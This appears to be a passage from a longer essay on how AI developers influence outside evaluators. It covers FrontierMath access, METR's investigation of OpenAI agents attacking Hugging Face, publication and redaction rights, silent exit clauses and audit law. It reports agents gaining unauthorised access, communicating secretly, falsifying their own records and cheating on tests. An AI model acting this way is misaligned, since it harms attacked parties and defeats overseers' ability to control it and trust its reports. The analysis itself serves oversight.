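A company can also gain an advantage through access to a test that others believe is independent. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public the same day. Epoch AI had signed an agreement not to reveal it sooner.

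More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. According to a forum post that The Decoder cites, they did not know of OpenAI's involvement, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. But OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions. It had promised not to train its models on them, but only verbally.

Even if OpenAI kept this promise, access could have helped it in other ways. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would solve 20% of such problems in the long run. On a set of 300 problems, their scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. If the versions' results were independent, the best of the ten would score about 23.6% on average. A developer with the solutions could find that version and announce its score, an option that a competitor without them would not have. There is no evidence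 that OpenAI did this, but a ban on training would not have prevented it.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said the organisation should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, especially with the mathematicians. He also said it had kept a separate set of problems private so that independent testing would remain possible. But Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, described this "holdout" set as still in development, so the safeguard was not ready when OpenAI announced its record. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

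Epoch AI promised to tell contributors more clearly about funding, access to data and intended use. It later arranged for OpenAI to receive the questions but not the solutions for 50 holdout problems. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI's figure may still have been right, because the model version, computing power and selection of problems may all have differed. The difference in results shows why a buyer or regulator should ask who ran a test as well as who wrote it.

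### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

After AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their terms in unusual detail.

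| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, mainly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned |
| Dates | OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July 2026 |
| Time | Two days on OpenAI's premises at first, later extended to six |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Models | No access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents; OpenAI said its own researchers had none either |
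| Money | No payment, but free credits for model use worth roughly $400,000 |
| Publication | Researchers could describe the high-level scope and terms; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

Six of the questions resembled ones METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The question was reasonable, and the answer was yes, partly because many of the test's tasks were impossible. It also suited OpenAI, because a badly designed test is a less worrying explanation for the behaviour than a badly trained model.

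The agreement excluded several questions that would have revealed more about OpenAI. The researchers could not investigate whether the incident was part of a pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also could not assess the extent of the security breach or the company's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies.

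OpenAI said it chose a period that began when a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The period left out agents' unauthorised communication since May, as well as damage to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The end date makes sense for a study of Hugging Face but not for a study of how well OpenAI controls its agents.

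### What changed when the researchers got more data

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers asked for broader records on 3 August but said they could continue without them if their report explained the limitations. OpenAI chose this option, saying that collecting the records would take substantial extra time.

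The researchers then tested how complete the transcripts were. They randomly sampled 100 messages between agents, 15 of which concerned the attack, and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then invited the researchers back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. This time its staff had selected the transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers took another sample of 100 messages, found exactly where an agent had written 93 of them, and probably identified the source of six more. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

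The larger set changed the findings. The researchers discovered only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the report would have lacked this finding, and the researchers would have had no reliable estimate of how much they were missing. OpenAI deserves credit for repeating the researchers' test and supplying more data when the result was unfavourable. The researchers' insistence on reporting the gap probably helped too, since OpenAI would have faced a published warning that most of the evidence was missing if it had not supplied more.

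They still could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask staff for each set of records. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a reprinted New York Times report, adds that they could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they stayed until 10 each night.

The researchers had so little time that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, and more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. OpenAI raised the limit on how fast the researchers could use its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

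The analysis relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. Wijk told the New York Times that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues warn that such errors may have made the agents' behaviour look better than it was, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception by the model.

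In a future investigation, researchers could have another developer's model analyse some of the same transcripts and compare the results. This might require the company to let a competitor's model run on its premises. The researchers could also read a small random sample themselves to estimate how often the AI analysis misses something important.

### What OpenAI could change in the report

OpenAI received drafts after each visit and returned several rounds of comments and redactions. The researchers then corrected errors and revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A private version contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published report, to protect its intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased some of the others.

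A statement at the top of the report says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This usefully shows readers how the researchers judged the redactions, but it does not cover the changes in tone. A reader cannot tell whether "serious" became "notable" because the first word was inaccurate or because OpenAI disliked it. The researchers could have listed every change made at OpenAI's request, with the reason for each, and let an outsider trusted by both sides check the list.

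OpenAI did not show the researchers its report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside their scope. The two reports came out on the same day. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's report covered the whole two-month incident in 38 pages, while METR's covered a smaller part in 91 pages. Readers therefore had an independent account of the attack on Hugging Face but mostly had to rely on OpenAI for the rest.

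### The case against the terms and METR's defence

One of the sharpest critics was Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works. He told the New York Times that the outsiders had investigated only a small part of what happened. He thought the damage to OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more than the part they investigated for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem.

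Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected trade secrets as an excuse. She said that investigators can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Secrecy and inspection can therefore coexist, but those industries have regulators with legal powers and long-established procedures, whereas METR had an agreement reached on the evening its researchers arrived.

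In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI whether it had restricted the researchers' access to any information. The report had already disclosed many of the restrictions, but only OpenAI could say what it had withheld without telling the researchers.

Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement because it brought in outsiders while OpenAI was still investigating. They say staff answered their questions openly at a busy time and the company shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They consider this an excellent precedent. Cotra told the New York Times that their view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days. This supports the case for such access, but it also suggests that more time might have changed their view again. OpenAI also called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use what it had learned to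 improve support for future investigations.

The critics and METR are partly answering different questions. The report is credible within its limits because METR included unflattering details, tested whether its data was complete and acknowledged many weaknesses. It does not show that OpenAI's safeguards now work or that the rest of the incident was less serious. A company that cited such a report as proof that outsiders had examined its safety would be overstating what the agreement allowed them to examine.

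### The next invitation

The researchers admit in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though the researchers say they still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

A developer that decides who investigates its incidents can influence even an evaluator that cares only about public safety, without making any threat. Suppose the evaluator expects four serious incidents at the developer over the next few years. It thinks the developer will invite it to investigate each one with a probability of 80% after a mild report, but only 50% after a harsh one. The harsh report would reduce the expected number of investigations from 3.2 to 2, so the evaluator might soften its wording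 now in order to learn more later.

This reasoning can be right in a single case and still do harm over time. If the evaluator softens every report to get the next invitation, it never uses its access for the intended purpose. The developer also learns that it can get milder reports by leaving the next invitation uncertain. An evaluator could resist this by deciding in advance which findings it will never soften, even if that means losing access.

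A longer agreement would reduce the incentive more reliably. If a developer commits to three investigations over two years, the evaluator cannot lose the second by writing a harsh report on the first. An outside body could choose the evaluator for each incident from a list, so that the developer could not reward or punish a particular one. The evaluator could also have one person negotiate access and another decide the report's wording, although both would still know that their organisation needs the developer's goodwill.

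Only a legal right of access would remove the developer's power to refuse. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and can work with outside experts such as METR. Such a body would need enough technical staff to know what to ask for, and it could come under political pressure. But a developer that disliked one of its reports could not exclude it from the next investigation.

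### More time, but still on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire address some of these problems. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is roughly 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Apollo will have access to selected unreleased models, earlier versions saved during training, relevant training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged.

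The scope is also broader than that of the Hugging Face investigation, whose agreement excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, and whether models have tried to do so during internal use.

OpenAI controls much of the access that outside assessors receive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. Transluce has access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October, when it called for access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

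Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what outsiders examine. thezvi is more positive, because nobody forced OpenAI to let in credible assessors, but agrees that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

"Technical infeasibility" is the easiest of the three grounds to stretch. In August OpenAI said that a fuller set of records would take substantial extra time, but it supplied a nearly complete set less than two weeks later. Some delays are genuine, and staff may find a quicker method once they have to look for one. Assessors could therefore keep a dated log of every request, the company's answer and the ground for any refusal. Without revealing any secrets, they could publish the number of refusals on each ground to show how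 often the company had decided that a question could not be answered.

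## Limiting influence through drafts and publication rights

A company that gives researchers good data may still restrict what they publish. Their contract usually says what the company may do with a draft. Its rights can range from reading the text a week early to ending the project before a draft exists. The table lists six such rights from weakest to strongest.

| Right | What the company can do | Legitimate purpose | Possible misuse |
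|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Read the text shortly before publication | Prepare answers for customers and the press | Publish a friendlier account first |
| Comment | Suggest changes that the researchers can reject | Correct errors | Soften the wording, or correct only the errors that hurt the company |
| Delay | Postpone publication for a fixed period | File a patent or repair a security hole | Keep a finding quiet until after a launch |
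| Redaction | Remove specified information | Protect trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker | Remove the evidence that makes a finding convincing |
| Approval | Stop the text or demand changes | Make sure that nothing confidential gets out | Stop a finding because it is unwelcome |
| Termination | End the project, the money or the access | Leave a project that has failed | Leave once the results look bad |

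A company that has only the right to comment on a draft can still distort the report, even if all its comments are accurate. Suppose a draft contains 20 factual errors, ten that make the company look worse than it is and ten that make it look better. The company's staff notice all 20 but report only the ten that make it look worse. The researchers correct those, and the published report contains ten errors, all in the company's favour. A second reader with no stake in the result could catch some of the remaining errors before publication.

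The harm done by delaying publication depends on the subject. A sixty-day delay matters little for a study of long-term trends, but if the study concerns a model that goes on sale in three weeks, many early buyers will decide before they can read it.

A right to redact confidential information protects it as well as a right to approve publication, provided the company has enough time to read the draft. Companies usually defend approval rights on confidentiality grounds, but approval adds only the power to block text that contains nothing confidential.

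### What agreements on clinical trials allow

The best evidence on how common these rights are comes from clinical trials, for which companies often hire university doctors to recruit and treat patients. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined trial protocols, the plans that researchers submit to an ethics committee before they begin. The protocols came from the 2000 to 2003 archives of six committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. The study's researchers did not ask the companies for permission, so companies could not opt out.

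Of 647 protocols with industry involvement, 456 mentioned an agreement on publication. In 393 of these (86%), the company could reject a manuscript or at least review it first. Another 39 left the academics free to publish, and the other 24 referred to separate documents. Restrictions were more common when a company was formally responsible for the trial (92% of agreements) than when the academics were (26%).

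The protocols were too ambiguous for Kasenda and colleagues to separate a right to reject a paper from a right to review it, so the 86% figure combines the two and does not show how many companies could veto a paper. They cite an earlier study of 88 Danish protocols, which found that companies could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

Kasenda and colleagues then found 268 papers from trials whose agreements they could read. The table compares what those papers reported with what the protocols stated.

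| What the paper said | Papers | Protocols that let the company review or reject the text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about an agreement | 197 | 177 (90%) |
| The authors were free to publish | 25 | 18 (72%) |
| The company could review or reject the text | 46 | 45 (98%) |

Across all 268 trials, 90% of the agreements contained a restriction. When a paper did not mention restrictions, readers therefore learned nothing about whether there were any, and they learned little from a statement that the authors had been free. Some authors who made that statement may reasonably have thought that a company's right to comment did not limit their freedom, but readers could not tell which right the company held.

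The study does not show how often companies used their rights, because the researchers did not ask the doctors. By April 2013, 61% of the trials with a restriction had led to a journal article, compared with 72% of those without one, but chance could easily explain the gap because only 39 trials were unrestricted. Across all 647 trials, the share was 60% both for trials run by companies and for those run by academics. These figures give no clear sign that the clauses stopped papers from being published, but they do not measure whether companies used the clauses to change papers.

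A company can also influence a paper through an employee who helps to write it. Two thirds of all the papers had at least one company employee as an author, as did 14 of the 37 that suggested unrestricted publication rights. All co-authors normally have to agree before submitting a paper. An evaluator that writes a paper with a developer therefore gives the developer something close to a right of approval, whatever the terms of their contract.

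*Academic vs. industry-sponsored trials* cites a study by Rasmussen and colleagues in which academics considered it beneficial to work with companies on the design, conduct and reporting of trials. Some still reported a loss of academic freedom, or disagreements, mostly about trial design and reporting. Publication rights would not have settled all of these disagreements, because a trial is designed long before its results are drafted.

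Universities can refuse to give sponsors the strongest rights over publication. In a 2004 survey cited by Kasenda and colleagues, about 85% of 107 American medical schools said they would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether results should be published. A small evaluator that needs one developer's unreleased model has much less bargaining power than a medical school, which has lawyers and other sponsors.

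The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors to avoid agreements that stop them from publishing independently. Kasenda and colleagues accept some delays, for example while a patent application is pending or until the main results of a trial at many hospitals are published. They do not accept that a patent can justify withholding results permanently, or that a general reference to confidentiality can justify a delay.

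### Coca-Cola's funding of obesity research

Companies sometimes accept much weaker rights. *International Study of Childhood Obesity, Lifestyle and the Environment (ISCOLE)* describes a contract under which Coca-Cola paid for the study and required only that it be global. The researchers say the company had no part in the design, analysis, writing or decision to publish. They sent Coca-Cola quarterly updates on practical matters such as recruitment and staff training, and an external board assessed the study's objectivity and the sponsor's role.

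This account comes from the people who received the money, so an outsider would want to see the contract. It does show that researchers can ask a large company for such terms. But the company still chooses what to fund, and according to *The physical activity and nutrition-related corporate social responsibility initiatives*, research funded by Coca-Cola has emphasised exercise over sugar when explaining weight gain.

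Lists of funded researchers do not solve the problem either. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018) checked Coca-Cola's "Transparency Lists" of 218 researchers against papers from 2008 to 2016 that declared the company's funding. They found that 471 authors, across 128 studies, were missing from the lists. Even a complete list would not have shown whether Coca-Cola could have stopped any of the papers from being published.

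### How METR's terms have changed

AI developers rarely publish their contracts with outside evaluators, but METR often states what control a company had over METR's text. These terms have varied with the developer and the type of work.

| Published | METR's work | Could a company stop it? | What METR had to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 | Yes | Some details and longer extracts from the model's reasoning |
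| October 2025 | Review of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss | Yes | A reference to an unpublished draft |
| May 2026 | Review of part of Anthropic's February risk report | Yes | Nothing |
| May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report on four companies | No, but each could withdraw silently | Some supporting details |
| June 2026 | Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, where conclusions relied on non-public information | Nothing that affected conclusions or tone |
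| November 2026 | Report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic | Not the overall conclusions about risk | Much of the key evidence |

After the GPT-5 report, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions in a forum comment. They covered the extracts, details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, and some context about an interim report. He said none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone. A list like this takes a few minutes to write and gives readers more information than a general assurance.

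The gpt-oss case shows how a reasonable confidentiality rule can keep useful evidence out of a review. Anyone can download and retrain gpt-oss, so OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could make it dangerous, and METR reviewed the method. One of METR's most urgent recommendations was that OpenAI state clear criteria for when a model counts as highly capable in a dangerous field. In discussing OpenAI's response to this recommendation, METR originally pointed out differences between the company's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers its drafts confidential.

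Confidential drafts are normal, and OpenAI may have applied the rule without thinking about the content. METR also kept its criticism that OpenAI had not published the criteria. But the removed passage concerned the one urgent recommendation, out of six, that METR considered only partly addressed, so readers lost evidence on the point where the two sides disagreed most.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Lawyers can check a text for confidential information, but approval by communications staff is harder to justify on those grounds because their usual job is to protect the company's public image.

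Anthropic has asked METR to review its risk reports. In October 2025, METR compared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). This gives readers a second opinion on material they cannot see, though METR may also need Anthropic's permission to publish its review.

In May 2026 Anthropic could still veto METR's review of a section on automated research. The section argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by doing research and development without people. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who could choose no probability lower than "less than 50%" when estimating whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR (2026) concluded that the evidence was inadequate but agreed on other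 grounds that the risk was very low.

Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but METR learned that one participant had never directly answered the question. METR shared its draft with Anthropic in April and then published two reviews, one of the risk report as it stood and one that allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The second, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), no longer holds the miscounted answer against Anthropic. Someone who read only that review would find no objection to how Anthropic had presented its evidence. Because METR published both, readers can see what the exchange of drafts changed.

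METR had published two versions of its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report in the same way. METR (2026) also promised to update its review if the final public report differed in ways that affected its opinions. Without such a commitment, a company could accept a favourable review of one draft and publish another.

The Frontier Risk Report, a joint report also from May, was the first large step away from company approval. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could not block its publication. METR sent them a draft a week beforehand as a courtesy and made small changes for accuracy or to add information. But the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to these changes.

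METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment", and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Most editors would cut a weak and irrelevant claim, so these omissions may not reflect sponsor influence. That depends on whether METR also left out equally weak favourable claims. An evaluator could check this by listing the claims it cuts and counting how many were favourable to the company.

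A month later METR again needed OpenAI's approval for a report, this time on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. Legally, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight they could rely on.

A company with the right to approve publication does not always use it to block criticism. OpenAI let METR report that the model had cheated more often in METR's standard test setup than any public model METR had evaluated. METR also reported that its estimate of how long a task the model could complete half the time ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. Anthropic likewise did not veto the review that called its evidence inadequate.

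METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's February risk report criticised details but did not find that the models posed a high risk, so they do not show what happens when the overall verdict is bad. The two reports that companies could not stop were more worrying. The Frontier Risk Report found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small operations without human knowledge, and the November report found that AI development at Anthropic was speeding up. These two reports also covered broader questions, so the difference may have nothing to do with the contracts.

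Readers also see only the reports that companies approved, and a company that blocked a report might be able to forbid any mention of it. Comparing the approved reports with ones that METR produced alone would not help much. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. The other three all cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, so any differences could come from the developers or the models rather than the publication terms.

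### What a redaction statement tells a reader

The Frontier Risk Report opens with a redaction summary statement similar to the one in the Hugging Face investigation. According to the statement, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

METR acknowledges that its judgement of what was important is subjective. It also acknowledges that companies removed interesting details from the Frontier Risk Report, though these removals did not lead it to qualify the statement.

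A redacted report can mislead readers even if its remaining statements are true. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests a developer's monitoring system with 100 simulated attacks, and the system catches 55. The evaluator writes that the system "catches most attacks", and the developer redacts the figure of 55 because it might encourage attackers. The conclusion is still true, so the evaluator may declare that nothing important is missing. A hospital that requires a catch rate of at least 95% might then buy the system without knowing how far short it falls.

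A redaction statement also does not cover information the company never supplied, changes in tone (as in the Hugging Face report), or a company's departure before publication. Each needs its own disclosure.

Statements are more credible if some are unfavourable, and METR made an unfavourable one in November 2026. Its staff had spent about 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR believed the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

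According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the German version of the report on uncutnews.ch, Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could not clearly describe some redactions without revealing what they were meant to protect. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

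The redactions also limited how precisely METR could state its estimates. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Without that analysis, an outside expert who disagrees with METR about the coming year has little specific reasoning to dispute.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, answered the report the same day. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and because they could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

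A reader with no stake in Anthropic might have asked for the second kind of redaction, but probably not the first. Both reasons can apply to the same sentence, so outsiders can't tell which one led to a redaction. McCandlish leads much of the company's safety work and is also its chief architect. It is also unclear whether the redactions made Anthropic look better or worse. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the same evidence of rapid progress might have attracted investors and alarmed regulators.

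According to its *Updates*, METR also reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that in October METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. Much the same could be said of METR's position in May.

### How silent exit can change a result

Under a silent exit clause, a company can leave an assessment before publication without anyone disclosing that it took part. METR offered this to the companies in the Frontier Risk Report. It prepared a private report for each company, and each could leave at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. A company could therefore have learned what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay.

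Suppose an evaluator gives four companies risk scores of 2, 3, 4 and 9, where 10 is the worst. The average is 4.5. If the company that scored 9 withdraws without readers knowing, the published average is 3 and the highest published score is 4. Every remaining score is correct, but the report no longer mentions the most dangerous company. This example is hypothetical, and no company is known to have left METR's exercise this way.

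The missing 9 matters more than the change in the average, because one badly controlled system could cause a disaster no matter how safe the others are. The clause can also affect companies that stay. A company that dislikes a paragraph can hint that it may leave, and the evaluator may cut the paragraph to save the rest of its work.

METR offered the clause to maintain good relations with the companies, and there is a case for it in a first attempt. If four companies join because they can leave quietly and one does, the public gets three assessments, more than if only two had joined on stricter terms. But those two might have included the company that left. An evaluator should therefore ask which companies would refuse a stricter clause, as well as how many.

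Naming the participants at the start would remove the secrecy and leave each company free to withdraw. If that deters too many companies, the evaluator could publish only the number that left. Few companies develop the most advanced AI, so readers might guess which ones left. That risk would discourage companies from joining, but also from leaving over a bad result.

### Terms that keep only the legitimate uses

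A contract can give the company a single, time-limited right to notice and comment. For example, the company might have ten working days to send written comments, after which the evaluator may publish. The evaluator decides which comments to accept, lists the changes it made in response and prints any reply the company wants included. A company that thinks the report is unfair can then say so in public, so it has less need to negotiate over wording.

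A company that wants to delay publication should have to give a specific reason and an end date. An unrepaired security hole might justify a delay of up to 90 days, and a patent application up to 60. If a launch falls within that period, the evaluator should be able to publish its risk rating before the launch and add the details later. Otherwise the company could find a reason to delay almost any report on a new model.

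The redaction clause should list what the company may remove, such as trade secrets, personal data and information that would help an attacker. It should also list what the company may not remove, including the overall conclusion, the risk rating and the fact that something was redacted. The company would mark each redacted passage with the reason, and the evaluator could offer a vaguer version instead. In the monitoring example above, the evaluator could warn the hospital by writing "between half and two thirds" without giving the exact figure.

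The two sides will sometimes disagree about whether a passage is secret or merely embarrassing. They could name someone in advance to read the unredacted text and decide within ten days. That person would need some technical knowledge and could not own shares in the company or expect work from either side. The report could then state how many passages the company removed for each reason and how many disputes the company won.

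With these terms in place, the company does not need an approval right. If OpenAI's review of METR's report was meant only to protect confidential information, OpenAI would lose nothing by putting that limit in the contract. METR says it wants to limit Anthropic's publication review to redactions, and Anthropic accepted that METR could freely publish its overall conclusions in the November report. An evaluator that can get only one concession should probably ask for the freedom to publish its overall conclusions, because even a conclusion with little evidence shows others what to investigate.

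A company should be able to end an evaluator's access, but not the evaluator's right to report what it has already seen. The contract can let the evaluator publish the date its access ended and, subject to the same redaction rules, its findings up to then. This right has to continue after the contract ends, since a company could otherwise remove it by cancelling the agreement.

Finally, the evaluator should publish these clauses word for word in every report. Medical papers that only described their agreements often left out the restrictions or contradicted them, and a sentence such as "the company reviewed this text" could refer to almost any right in the first table.

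## Checking and enforcing a separation

A developer can sign a contract with strict publication terms and still pressure researchers informally, for example by having a product manager call one the evening before a draft is due. Whether it does so depends partly on how likely it is to be caught and what the consequences would be.

### When a penalty deters a breach

Suppose a company gains *G* by breaking a rule. Someone detects the breach with probability *p*, and detection costs the company *L* in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. On average, the company loses by breaking the rule if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*.

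In a hypothetical case, a developer can launch a model three weeks earlier and earn an extra $10 million if its safety unit drops a warning from a report. The unit writes 40 reports a year, and the company would lose $50 million if the omission became known.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Loss if detected | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule that nobody checks | 2% | $50 million | $1 million |
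| Same rule, double the penalty | 2% | $100 million | $2 million |
| Auditor compares all versions of 10 random reports and spots every improper change | 25% | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| Same audit, but the auditor spots only three in five improper changes | 15% | $50 million | $7.5 million |

Only the third arrangement deters the company. With a 2% chance of detection, the loss would have to exceed $500 million before the written rule deterred a company that cared only about money. The last row shows that an auditor who lacks the technical knowledge to recognise a softened finding may not deter anything.

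The penalty also has to grow with the number of breaches. If the company softens four of the 40 reports, it gains $40 million, and the chance that at least one of the four is among the auditor's ten is about 70%. With a single penalty of $50 million, the expected loss is $35 million, so softening four reports is profitable even though softening one was not. If the company instead loses $50 million for every softened report the auditor finds, the expected loss is $50 million, which is more than the company gains.

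The person who breaks the rule may have different amounts to gain and lose than the company does. A product manager might gain a $200,000 bonus by launching on time but risk losing a job worth $1 million over the next few years. A 25% chance of dismissal would then be enough to deter the manager, even if the company would profit. The bank settlement included penalties of this kind for two analysts.

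Penalties do not deter people who do not know they are breaking a rule. In the pharmacy example, the colleague who changed "dangerous" to "suboptimal" did not realise that the edit broke one. An auditor who compares the versions can still find such a change and have the original word restored, so checks are worth having even where penalties have no effect.

### Who can find a breach

Checking a separation requires evidence that model testing doesn't provide, such as pay plans, budgets, earlier drafts and conversations with the researchers. An evaluator can test a model for months without learning who edited the safety unit's report on it.

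The researchers are the most likely to notice a breach, but they risk the most by reporting it. A board committee can ask for any document, though it usually has to ask the managers it is meant to check. An outside auditor can compare documents with what staff say, if its contract lets it see the documents and interview staff. Readers of the published report have almost no chance of noticing a breach. No AI developer is publicly known to have an outside monitor like those at the sanctioned banks.

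### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois comes closest to requiring an outside check on this separation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. California and New York also regulate such developers, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

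The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the main section of the Act, which obliges the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures the developer carries it out, but the Act does not say whom safety researchers should report to or who may edit their work. If a developer promises in its framework that product managers will not see drafts, the auditor has to check whether it kept that promise. Without such a promise, the auditor has little to test on this point. The auditor must still assess in the audit report whether the developer has given the senior staff responsible for its controls enough power.

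Independence has a narrow meaning in the Act. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. These provisions do not stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the following year, so an auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The Act does not set a waiting period for auditors who used to work for the developer, although the audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people involved.

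The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. This is a stronger right of access than most evaluators have negotiated. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and information that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The Act does not name anyone to settle disputes between auditor and developer over redactions. It exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information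 requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to obtain some. However, its audit provisions give officials access only to the redacted version.

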